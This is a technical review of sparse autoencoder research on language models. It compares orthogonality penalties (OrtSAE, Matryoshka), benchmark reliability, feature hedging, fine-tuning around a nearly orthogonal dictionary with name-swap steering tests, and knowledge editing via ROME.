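| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.323 |
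| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.316 |

OrtSAE reduced absorption by 57% on Gemma and 53% on Llama compared with BatchTopK. On Gemma, it failed to capture 16.4% of the variation, up from 15.7% with BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE almost eliminated absorption but failed to capture 18.9% of the variation. The choice between OrtSAE and Matryoshka depends on whether a user cares more about reliable broad features or accurate reconstruction.

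The effect on the language model's predictions was smaller still. Korznikov and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 12 with each SAE's reconstructions and measured the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. The loss was 2.4533 without any SAE. With an average of 70 active features, it was 2.5312 for BatchTopK and 2.5319 for OrtSAE. With 40 active features, the gap roughly tripled, from 0.0007 to 0.0023. This fits the arithmetic above, in which needing an extra active feature does more harm when fewer can be active, but differences this small could also be noise.

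Jin and colleagues trained OrtSAE again, with five random seeds, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and an average of 100 active features. Absorption fell from 0.191 with BatchTopK to 0.082 with OrtSAE, which matched the model's original predictions about as well. Jin and colleagues had developed a competing method and had no reason to favour OrtSAE, so this is good evidence that the reduction is real. The benefit varied between models. In single runs, absorption fell by a third on Llama-3-8B (0.147 to 0.098), while Qwen3-8B had hardly any to remove (0.007 to 0.003).

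A side effect in the same comparison was that 4.61% of OrtSAE's features never fired, against 0.06% of BatchTopK's. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, that is about 3,000 dead features instead of 40. Jin and colleagues suggest that OrtSAE applies the same pressure to every feature and so can push a rare one away from a useful direction before it has settled. Their own penalty, which is weaker for rarely active features, left 0.90% dead.

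They also found that strengthening their penalty kept reducing absorption, but beyond a certain point the model's predictions deteriorated. Low absorption alone therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is good. When they removed the part of the penalty that exempts dissimilar features, absorption stayed low at 0.052, but the score for preserving the model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

### Benchmark scores

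Korznikov and colleagues also ran four tests from the benchmark suite SAEBench. OrtSAE clearly beat BatchTopK on only one, spurious correlation removal. In this test, the experimenter trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which profession and gender are always linked, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features for gender are switched off. At layer 20, OrtSAE scored 0.322 on Gemma and 0.151 on Llama, compared with 0.308 and 0.103 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE did better on both models, with 0.385 and 0.191.

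At layer 12, OrtSAE modestly improved scores on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the features for one class damages only that class's classifier. It made no real difference on sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of features can detect a concept, or on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed without changing the others. Language models rated the features about as easy to interpret as before.

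The two tests that improved are the least trustworthy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises researchers to stop using both. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin also reran the test on a single Gemma SAE and estimated that, at the usual setting, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.031 for a one-run comparison to be meaningful. The gain on Gemma (0.014) is below that threshold, while the gain on Llama (0.048) is above it, though the threshold may differ for Llama.

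The unchanged scores don't show that the edit was harmless either. The same six researchers later trained SAEs with parts frozen at random values or held close to them (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on RAVEL. Tests that barely distinguish nearly random directions from trained ones would probably miss moderate damage to the directions.

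Explained variance has a similar weakness. In the same study, the researchers built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs, not including OrtSAE, reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. OrtSAE's small loss of explained variance therefore doesn't show whether its features moved toward the model's directions or away from them. A synthetic test in which some true directions overlap would help settle this.

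### What a lower composition score means

Part of the fall in composition may follow from the penalty itself, because perpendicular directions are inherently harder to break down into shared parts. Suppose a dictionary has features for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, each an equal mix of a colour and a shape. The features for red squares and red circles share the red component and have a cosine of 0.5. A second SAE with one entry for each colour and each shape reconstructs all four features exactly.

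If the penalty made the four features perpendicular, they would no longer share these pieces and the score would fall. But the encoder determines when a feature fires, so the first feature could still fire only on red squares, which would leave its meaning as composite as before.

The effect can be large. The second SAE in these experiments has a quarter as many entries as the first. If the m features were all perpendicular, m/4 entries could span at most m/4 dimensions and capture at most a quarter of the features' total squared length. Real dictionaries have far more features than dimensions, so this exact limit doesn't apply, but separating the features still leaves fewer shared pieces for the second SAE to find.

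The composition score also appears to reflect more than the angles between features. On Llama, an older SAE design with a plain sparsity penalty had closer neighbours than BatchTopK (average cosine 0.517 against 0.327) but a lower composition score (0.413 against 0.461). Reconstruction was also nearly as good after the edit as before, which would be surprising if the penalty that pushes features apart had only moved many frequently active features away from the data.

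Korznikov and colleagues give examples of genuine separation. A BatchTopK feature that fires on the word "Queen" is close to a sum of two OrtSAE features, one for that word and one for titles and royalty in general. Another, for "jaw", is close to a sum of features for that word, for mouths, and for the letters "aw". These cases fit the account of absorption well. But the researchers looked for them among features that OrtSAE could rebuild with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so the examples do not show how common such clean separations are.

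A fairer test of composition would measure when features fire as well as their directions, for example by checking whether a feature for "red" fires on both red circles and red squares. Researchers could also compute the composition score for a random dictionary of the same size, to see how low the score falls when nothing has been learned.

### New features and displaced features

Korznikov and colleagues also report that OrtSAE discovers 9% more distinct features. This figure comes from comparing one OrtSAE with one BatchTopK SAE. They call a feature unique if its cosine similarity with every feature in the other dictionary is below 0.2. By this measure, 9% of the OrtSAE features (about 5,900) were unique, compared with 1.5% of the BatchTopK features. The 9% is therefore a share of the OrtSAE dictionary, not an increase in the number of concepts.

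Some of these features may be old ones that now point in new directions. Suppose an old child feature pointed along (1, 0.2), almost the same way as its parent, and the penalty turned it to (0, 1). Its cosine with its old direction would be just under 0.2, so it would count as unique even if it fired on exactly the same word. The child feature in the example above would not count as unique, because its new direction, also (0, 1), still has a cosine of 0.71 with its old one.

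Dead features could also inflate the count. A random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically has a cosine of no more than about 0.09 with the closest of 65,536 others, so a dead feature that stayed near a random starting point would be counted as unique. If OrtSAE's dead features stayed near such points and the comparison included them, the 4.61% of features that Jin and colleagues found to be dead would account for about half of the 9%. That is an upper estimate, because the two figures come from separate training runs with different numbers of active features.

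Leask and colleagues developed a better test, called stitching, in which they insert a feature from one SAE into another and check whether the reconstruction improves. It improves if the feature carries information that the second SAE lacked, and gets worse if the second SAE already represented the same thing. In GPT-2, they added features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768. Features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and those above 0.7 tended to worsen it. Applying the test to the OrtSAE features that look unique would distinguish new information from displacement.

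It would also need a baseline, because SAEs differ even without an orthogonality penalty. Chanin cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers train the same SAE from different random seeds. This variation can't easily explain why OrtSAE has six times as many unmatched features as BatchTopK, since it should affect both dictionaries about equally. But it makes a single comparison between two dictionaries weak evidence about any particular feature.

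Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features. The larger ones captured some information that the smaller ones missed, but they also used different features for information the smaller ones already had. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into pieces such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that there may be no single correct dictionary and that the best size depends on the task. If so, an orthogonality penalty selects one of several usable dictionaries, and the angles between its features depend partly on the researcher's choices.

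Dictionaries trained from different seeds disagree partly because the training loss allows more than one solution. An SAE can represent the dominant axis of the activations with one aligned feature, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding a penalty on feature strengths in GPT-2 favoured the single aligned feature and made the most important features more similar across seeds. The orthogonality penalty might also make dictionaries agree more, which researchers could check by training several OrtSAEs and counting the features that recur.

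If a stable core of features exists, it offers another way to check an orthogonality penalty. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* found features that recurred across different training data and across two embedding models. The penalty would be easier to trust if it left such features in place and moved only the unstable ones.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires separate features for the parent and the child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when the dictionary has room for only one of them, the SAE makes a different error, mixing part of the missing concept into the feature it has.

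Their simplest example has two perpendicular concepts and an SAE with a single feature. The first concept occurs alone in 20% of cases, and together with the second in 5%. The second never occurs alone. Suppose the feature always fires with strength 1 and adds (1, b), where b is the amount of the second concept mixed in. The expected squared error is

0.20 b² + 0.05 (1 − b)²

which is smallest at b = 0.2, not at 0. The trained SAE behaved much like this, and its direction contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixture does not make the feature fire any more often. When two concepts tended to avoid each other, the SAE mixed in a negative amount.

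To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training, and recorded how far the old directions moved along the new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was severe in dictionaries of up to about 4,000 features and much weaker in larger ones, though still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In one case they added a single feature, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction represented the "rel" attribute, which such links use. So the old feature's angles had depended on which other features the dictionary contained.

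Hedging is the main weakness of the Matryoshka SAE. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested groups:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ₙ uses only the first n features and the sum runs over a few values of n. If the feature for an initial S is in an inner group and the one for "short" is outside it, the inner group has to represent "short" without its special feature. The S feature can't stay off on that word without raising the inner group's error, which explains the very low absorption. But each inner group is in effect a small SAE, and small SAEs hedge. Chanin and colleagues found that giving the inner groups less weight improved several scores, because absorption and hedging pull the parent's encoder in opposite directions. No single set of weights balanced the two errors for every feature.

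Korznikov and colleagues are only partly right that OrtSAE avoids hedging because it has no small inner groups. Ordinary SAEs of the same size also hedge to some extent, and the orthogonality penalty can't correct this because a concept without its own feature has no angle for the penalty to act on.

### Hierarchies and rings

A dictionary of well-separated features may describe some relations between concepts badly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) builds on earlier evidence that a language model represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. OrtSAE can represent this part of the structure by keeping a feature for "dog" and using a perpendicular one for what distinguishes corgis.

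In this account, the vectors that distinguish the breeds all lie in a small subspace, so if there are many breeds, some of the vectors must be close together. A penalty on close neighbours would push the breeds' features out of the subspace or leave some breeds without a feature.

Muchane and colleagues avoid this by building the hierarchy into the SAE. Each broad feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the broad feature is active and selects one narrow feature. They apply an orthogonality penalty only to the broad features, penalizing overlap between one feature's encoder vector and another's decoder direction. The narrow features can be as close together as best fits the data. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE. They are unsure whether the penalty helps separate concepts, but they found that it greatly reduced the number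 of dead features, whereas the penalty in OrtSAE seems to have increased it.

Narrow features can also disappear because the SAE saves effort by using only the broad one. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for an SAE that pays a cost λ for each active feature. Suppose k related concepts are active together, and each consists of a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. Coding them separately costs kλ. Using only the shared direction costs λ plus an error of kα², which is cheaper when

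λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two concepts with α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5. An orthogonality penalty gives no protection here, because a single broad feature without narrow ones has no close neighbours. A dictionary could therefore score well on separation even though it has lost distinctions that the model makes.

Rings pose a similar problem. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs covered the circle with features that each fired on a short arc, and adding features kept reducing the loss slightly. Neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.71 when 8 are evenly spaced around the circle, and 0.97 when 24 are. OrtSAE would penalize both arrangements heavily. Four directions at right angles incur no penalty and can reconstruct any point on the circle with at most two active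 at a time. But on a ring of months, each of these would fire for nearly half the year, so none would represent December alone.

Whether this is damage depends on what the dictionary is for. Someone who wants to find or steer "December" would lose a useful feature. But Michaud and colleagues worry that SAEs waste much of their capacity on covering such shapes. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct concepts, because most of the other features covered a single common manifold. A penalty on close neighbours would free some of that capacity for rarer concepts.

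It is unclear how often real SAEs cover manifolds this way. When the points in the toy data also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra features. The average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.354 in BatchTopK on Gemma suggests that most features are not part of a tightly covered ring, although a minority could be. One could test this directly by training both kinds of SAE on a layer where the model is known to arrange the months in a ring and seeing which month features survive.

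## Fine-tuning a language model around an almost orthogonal dictionary

OrtSAE changes only the dictionary, whereas Miller and colleagues also retrained Gemma 2 2B to run on a dictionary of almost orthogonal features. This makes their experiment the closest existing case to directly editing the relations among SAE features inside a working model.

The penalty did not measurably reduce the model's accuracy in school mathematics, and swapping one name's feature for another's produced the intended name more often. But there was only one training run per penalty, and every test of the model's ability used mathematics problems.

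### The two training steps

Miller and colleagues started from a public TopK SAE with 65,536 features and trained it further to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² + λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where the sum runs over pairs of different features. They did this four times, with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and allowed 20 active features per token. The training text was MetaMathQA, a set of about 395,000 mathematics questions with worked answers, built partly by rewording the training problems of GSM8K.

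To save computation, they applied the penalty at each step to only 1,024 randomly drawn features. Any given pair is drawn together about once every 4,096 steps. One pass through the data takes about 23,000 steps at 16 examples per step, so the penalty acts on a particular pair about six times, far less often than in OrtSAE.

Even a small λ matters because the sum covers about 524,000 pairs. If the dictionary had the lowest average overlap that the Welch bound allows, the sum would still be about 220. At the strictest setting, that would add 0.022 to the loss, as much as a reconstruction error of 2.2% of the activation's squared length. A single pair with a cosine of 0.55 adds only 0.3 to the sum, so the total mostly reflects the many small overlaps.

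The penalty uses inner products, which equal cosines only when every direction has length 1. If the lengths could change during training, the SAE could also lower the penalty by shortening its directions. Miller and colleagues measured the penalty term on features that fired at least once in the test data and found that it fell steadily as λ rose. This is good evidence of less overlap, but the drop reflects angles alone only if the lengths were fixed.

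In the second step they froze the decoder and inserted the SAE after layer 12 of the model's 26. They then trained the model on MetaMathQA again, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds a small trainable correction:

W x becomes W x + U V x

U is a tall, narrow matrix and V is a short, wide one. The number of columns in U is the rank, here 128. If W is a square matrix with 2,304 rows, the correction has about 590,000 trainable numbers, compared with 5.3 million in W. The SAE's encoder could also adapt in this step.

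At each token, the later layers now receive only a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of 20 decoder directions. The cosines between decoder directions are therefore a property of the model at this layer, which would not be true if the SAE were only used to describe the model's activations. The layers before and after the SAE could both adjust to the new directions, which the earlier two-feature example suggested they would need to do.

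### How a push on one feature reaches others

The argument for the penalty is that less overlap should make interventions cleaner. Miller and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in their Theorem 4.1.

Let z be the list of true feature strengths, so that the activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the decoder directions, each of length 1. The simplified model reads each feature by taking the inner product of x with that feature's direction, which gives ẑ = DᵀDz. If all the directions were perpendicular, ẑ would equal z. A fixed matrix A turns strengths into scores, which are then converted to probabilities in the usual way. The ideal output depends on Az, and the model's actual output depends on Aẑ.

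Suppose an experimenter adds δ to the strength of feature j. The reading of another feature k changes by

δ (dₖ · dⱼ)

which is δ times their cosine. With a push of 200, the strength used in the name-swap test below, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.55 gains 110. If an edit lowered the cosine to 0.1, the neighbour would gain 20, and at 0.02 it would gain 4.

The theorem adds up these leaks. Averaged over the choice of feature j, it states that

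E‖y − ŷ‖² ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(DᵀD − I)z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ² (d − 1) μ

Here y and ŷ are the ideal and actual output probabilities after the push, ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, d is the number of features, and μ is the mean squared cosine over all pairs. The first term is the interference present before the push, and the second is the leak the push causes.

The derivation of the bound starts from the error in the readings after the push, which is (DᵀD − I)(z + δeⱼ), where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths. Turning scores into probabilities at least halves any difference, so it reduces the squared difference to a quarter or less. Multiplying that quarter by the earlier factor of two gives the ½ in the bound. The squared leak from feature j is δ² times the sum of the feature's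 squared cosines with all the others, and this leak averages δ²(d − 1)μ.

The bound is very loose at the scale of a real dictionary. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, (d − 1)μ cannot fall below about 27. The combined leak is then a vector about five times as long as the push, even though each neighbour gains very little. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities can never exceed 2, but for a push of 200, the bound's second term stays below 2 only if ‖A‖ is less than about 0.002. The theorem therefore supports reducing the average overlap, but it gives no useful estimate of the damage in Gemma.

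It also assumes that the model reads each feature along the feature's own decoder direction, but a trained layer can choose a direction that reduces interference. In the earlier example with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), a layer that reads along (1, −0.75) gets 1 from the first feature and 0 from the second, despite their cosine of 0.6. When the features outnumber the dimensions, no set of linear readings can remove interference for every feature, but a layer could still remove it for the features that matter most.

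Later layers may also remove small leaks before they affect the output, which the theorem does not account for. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports signs that language models do this. According to a forum post with the same title, they might have to, because a network that computes with features in superposition must suppress interference while preserving the signal. If Gemma corrects errors this way, many tiny leaks could be harmless while one large leak onto a close neighbour still affects the output, and the average μ would be the wrong thing to minimize.

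Finally, the theorem counts every overlap as an error. In a special case where a random set of K features is active, with independent strengths that average zero and have variance σ², both terms depend on the average overlap:

½‖A‖² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

Real features do not fit the theorem's assumptions. Active SAE features nearly always have positive strengths, and related ones tend to fire together, which is when Prieto and colleagues found overlap useful. Miller and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that less overlap gives a smaller mismatch, but they built the simulation on the theorem's setup, so it does not test these assumptions.

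### Mathematical accuracy and the cost of the SAE itself

On the GSM8K test set, accuracy did not differ significantly across the four penalties, and if anything it rose slightly with λ. All four models scored just below the 66.5% to 77.7% reported for 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, although Gemma 2 2B has fewer than half as many parameters.

This comparison isolates the penalty's effect on performance, because the model with λ = 0 also runs through an SAE and had the extra training. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much the SAE itself lowers performance. Measuring that would require a Gemma 2 2B trained on MetaMathQA without an SAE, and the larger models are no substitute.

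Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured separately how much inserting an SAE degrades a model. They put an ordinary SAE into a model, froze the SAE, and trained low-rank corrections to the model's weights. They trained these corrections to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE, which should bring the model back to its original behaviour. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

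| Model | No SAE | SAE inserted | SAE inserted, model adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

Inserting the SAE into the smallest model caused a drop of 5.1 points, and adaptation recovered 1.6 of them. These SAEs had no orthogonality penalty, so a drop of several points can occur before anyone edits an angle. The drop was probably larger for Miller and colleagues, at least before adaptation, because they allowed only 20 active features. Chen and colleagues suggest that SAEs with fewer active features start with a larger gap in the model's loss.

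Across the SAEs tested, adaptation closed 30% to 55% of that gap. Although predictions improved on average, they got worse on 37% of tokens. Correcting only the layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from correcting all later layers. This is encouraging for relational edits because it suggests that the first layer that receives the changed activations can make most of the adjustment.

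Adaptation can also improve steering when all the angles stay the same. Chen and colleagues steered with a feature for Donald Trump and measured the increase in the likelihood the model assigned to texts about him, on a scale from 0 to 100. The increase was 2.5 points larger in the adapted model, with no clear change on unrelated texts. For three other features, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.0 points. Comparing one of Miller and colleagues' penalized models with the original Gemma would therefore mix the benefit of adaptation with the effect of the new angles. Their comparison with λ = 0 avoids this.

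Chen and colleagues adapted their model on general text and rewarded it for staying close to its original predictions. Miller and colleagues adapted theirs on mathematics and rewarded correct next tokens, so nothing in their second step protected the model's other abilities from side effects.

### The name-swap test

To test whether interventions were cleaner, Miller and colleagues found features for 12 male first names, such as Jason, Mike and Andrew. They wrote each name into 30 word problems. Whenever the feature for the name in the problem fired, they switched it off and set the feature for a different name to a strength of 200. With 11 possible replacements for each name, this gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases.

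The features for these names had the same positions in all four dictionaries, because all four started from the same SAE. Miller and colleagues tried nine strengths from 10 to 750 and found that 200 worked best for every model, so the choice did not favour any one penalty. They also accepted common variants of the names, such as "Jack" for Jackson.

At the strictest penalty, the right new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Another version of the paper gives 70.9% and 60.1%, a similar gap. The old name appeared in 0.7% of cases at λ = 10⁻⁵ and in none at the other settings. Removing the old name was therefore easy in every model, and the penalty helped to insert the new one.

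The rise was statistically significant, but the intervals cover only variation among test cases, not variation between training runs, and each penalty had one run. The 3,960 cases also reuse the same 12 names and 30 problems, so they are far from independent. A problem that happens to suit a particular model affects 132 cases.

Two other measures of the same swaps were worse at the two intermediate penalties than with no penalty. ROUGE-L recall is the share of one text's words that reappear in the same order in another, so a higher score means that the swap disturbed less of the wording. It was 0.746 and 0.730 at the intermediate penalties, against 0.763 with no penalty. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, measures the disturbance among the features, so lower is better. It was 0.254 and 0.235, against 0.222 with no penalty.

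The rate of correct names rose with each increase in λ. But a model can evidently get better at writing the intended name while more of the surrounding text and features change, so lower overlap may not always make interventions cleaner. Differences between training runs could also explain the mixed result, and repeating each setting with several random seeds would help to distinguish between these explanations.

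Correct answers in this test are weak evidence that the model uses the new concept properly. A problem about how many pages someone writes in a year has the same answer whether the writer is Mike or Jason, so a model that ignored the name would still answer correctly. The score measures whether the swap disturbed the arithmetic. The score did not change significantly with the penalty in either model that Miller and colleagues tested.

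Some answers in the published list of problems are also wrong. In one problem, 8 gallons of root beer remain for four people, but the listed answer is 350 instead of 2. In another, a man waits 145 minutes for a train, but the listed answer is 27. If the scoring used these answers, all four models would have lost marks on both problems, but the count of correct names would not change.

The swap that produced Aquaman is more striking because the replacement feature did not represent a name. An automatic description linked it to aquarium capacity and fish populations, yet in place of a person's name it produced a character who fits the sentence. This is a single selected example, but it shows that later layers can process a moved feature according to its context.

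### Animals and locations

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with five animals in 16 problems and five locations in 7 problems. Swapping each concept for each of the other four gives 320 animal cases and 140 location cases. In the animal results, the effect depends on the strength of the new feature. The first figure in each pair in this table is for the model without a penalty, and the second is for the model with the strictest penalty.

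| Strength of new feature | New animal appears | Old animal appears | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.3% / 48.7% | 14.7% / 34.4% | 60.0% / 78.4% |
| 50 | 92.2% / 91.2% | 0.3% / 2.8% | 61.9% / 71.6% |
| 200 | 90.6% / 93.4% | 0% / 0% | 62.8% / 72.5% |
| 300 | 79.7% / 91.2% | 0% / 0% | 63.7% / 73.1% |
| 500 | 54.4% / 67.8% | 0.6% / 0.3% | 59.7% / 66.2% |

At low strength, the swap worked less well in the penalized model. The new animal appeared less often, and the old one remained more than twice as often. At high strength, the penalized model did better. Both results would be expected if close neighbours carry part of a feature's effect, because without them a weak intervention achieves less and a strong one spreads less to other features.

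The pattern is close to a test of the trade-off suggested by the steering studies, but not a clean one, because the training also changed the model's weights and could have changed how strongly the features normally fire. A steering strength of 10 may be a smaller fraction of a feature's usual activation in one model than in the other. Dividing each steering strength by the feature's average activation would remove this ambiguity.

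The higher accuracy on the animal problems does not show that the penalty made swaps less harmful. The penalized model's largest lead, 18.4 points, came at strength 10, where many of the swaps failed. As the strength rose to 200, the penalized model's accuracy fell by about 6 points, while the other model's rose by about 3. The penalized model may have been better at these problems before any swaps. There were only 16 problems, so a lead of 18 points could come from three of them.

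The rate of correct words in location swaps gave no evidence that the penalty makes swaps cleaner. At strength 200, the new location appeared in 56.4% of cases with the strictest penalty and 60.0% without one, a difference of five cases out of 140. At strength 500, the gap was larger (56.4% against 65.7%). Miller and colleagues point out that a solution often has no reason to mention where a problem is set, which explains the low rates in every model but not why the penalized model had a lower rate. Accuracy at strength 200 was 91.4% for both.

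Text overlap and feature divergence also gave a mixed picture:

| Penalty λ | Animals: text overlap | Animals: feature divergence | Locations: text overlap | Locations: feature divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

The strictest penalty clearly improved text overlap for animals and feature divergence for locations. In both cases, its confidence intervals do not overlap those of the unpenalized model. The other two comparisons show no clear difference. The intermediate penalties helped with animals but not with locations, so the effect of modestly reducing feature overlap seems to depend on the concept.

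### A second model

The same procedure on Llama 3.2 1B gave some support to the name result. Miller and colleagues again placed the SAE after layer 12, which is three quarters of the way through this 16-layer model. The dictionary had only 14,336 features. Its creators had designed it for 48 active features, but Miller and colleagues again allowed 20.

In 180 cases, the right name appeared more often with each stricter penalty, and the difference was significant. The old name was harder to remove than in Gemma and sometimes remained at every setting, though it did so less often at the two strictest penalties. The best strength was about 20, a tenth of the value for Gemma, so a strength that suits one model does not transfer to another.

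Mathematical accuracy after the swaps was lower at the two stricter penalties. The intervals were too wide to establish or rule out a real loss, so a larger test would be needed. A loss is plausible because a smaller dictionary with fewer active features than it was designed for has less room to compensate for separated directions.

### Lost features and untested abilities

The clearest side effect of the penalty in Gemma was the loss of working features. At λ = 10⁻⁴, the model used about two thirds as many features as it did without a penalty. Miller and colleagues suspect that this loss is inherent in strict orthogonality. The loss is consistent with the geometry, since fewer features are easier to keep nearly orthogonal, and it resembles the rise in dead features that Jin and colleagues found with OrtSAE.

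The loss of features also makes the name-swap results harder to explain. Interventions may have improved because the remaining features were closer to orthogonal, or because the information about a name was now concentrated in fewer features. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by removing a third of the features from the unpenalized dictionary, adapting the model again, and repeating the swaps. If the swaps improved about as much, the angles between features would not be the main cause.

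The penalty could also damage features for subjects other than mathematics. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction error trains only the active features. A feature for Arabic script or legal language would rarely be active on MetaMathQA, so the reconstruction error would do almost nothing to preserve its direction. But the penalty draws from the whole dictionary, so it would still push the feature away from its neighbours. The feature could end up with a useless direction, and a mathematics test wouldn't detect the damage.

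No test covered abilities outside mathematics, so the size of this damage is unknown. Running the four models on general text and on a broad benchmark such as MMLU would measure it. The comparison should include Gemma trained on MetaMathQA without an SAE, because narrow training could itself weaken other skills. Miller and colleagues also report stable scores on an automatic test of feature interpretability, but these can't replace the tests above because they can stay high even for nearly random directions.

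A more demanding intervention would swap concepts that change the answer. Replacing "twice" with "three times", or "week" with "month", should lead to a different and predictable number. A model with clean features would have to use the new concept correctly in its calculation without changing anything else. This test would also be more relevant to concepts whose order matters, such as months, because the angles between their features may be part of the calculation.

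Miller and colleagues also applied the same pressure to all pairs, so their results do not show the effect of separating two chosen features while trying to keep the other angles fixed. *SONI*, a student project described in a forum post, proposes fine-tuning with targeted noise to make only selected directions perpendicular, because separating everything would, on its account, use up too much of a model's capacity. The unchanged GSM8K scores show that a general reduction in overlap did not hurt performance on one narrow task, but a model that has to handle many subjects needs more of its features.

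The decoder stayed frozen during the second step, so the angles could not change as the model adapted. Nobody then unfroze the decoder and continued training, with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, the ordinary reconstruction loss could draw related features together again, as Dorrell's condition suggests. Even with the decoder frozen, further training could teach the model to express a concept through a different combination of features. That would undo the clean correspondence between a feature and a name without changing any cosine.

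## Knowledge edits that break the ordering of related concepts

Miller and colleagues changed the angles between thousands of features at once and tested the model only on mathematics. Researchers who study knowledge editing instead change one fact in a model's weights and then check how much else has changed. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that distorted relations accompany a loss of ability. In the paper's small test world, an edit that moved one answer by two places in a cycle of 2,048 lowered the model's accuracy by about 67 percentage points.

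These edits change the model rather than an SAE dictionary. The experiments measured distances between the model's own representations of concepts, without using an SAE.

### How knowledge editing works

Knowledge editing replaces a stored fact, such as the name of a country's president, by changing a small part of the weights directly. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a widely used method, treats a matrix W in one of the model's feed-forward layers as a memory. The layer turns the subject of a sentence into a vector k, called the key, and the product Wk, called the value, helps to produce the answer. ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that the subject's key k* produces it:

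W′ = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / s, where s = k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*

C is the average of k kᵀ over ordinary text. MEMIT, a later method, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

The same formula shows how an edit reaches other facts. For any other key k, the value changes by

(v* − W k*) × (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / s

This is a form of interference, because the change disappears only if the two keys are perpendicular after C rescales them. Over ordinary text, the fraction on the right has a root-mean-square size of 1/√s, and s averages n, the number of entries in a key. If the network in this experiment has its software's usual proportions, n is 96, and a typical unrelated key receives about a tenth of the change. In Llama 3 8B, n is 14,336 and the typical share is below 1%. A single edit should therefore do more unintended damage in a very small network.

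### A world of three rings

Nishi and colleagues arranged 2,048 numbered entities in three different random cycles. In each cycle, eight relations link an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. A training sequence alternates entities and relations, and might begin "entity 1, four steps clockwise in cycle I, entity 4". The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next token in these sequences.

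They tested the model on direct recall, logical inference and compositional inference. Direct recall covers facts that appeared in training. Logical inference covers facts the model saw in only one direction, so it has to work out who precedes an entity from who follows it. Compositional inference covers pairs of relations the model had not seen combined. Before any edit, the model did nearly as well on both kinds of inference as on recall, so it had learned more than a list of facts.

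To examine the model's representations, the researchers fixed one relation, ran every entity through the model with it, and collected the vectors after the second attention layer. The vectors lay on a ring in the order of the corresponding cycle. Every relation had such a ring, but only at the token that names the relation, where the model has enough information to identify the cycle.

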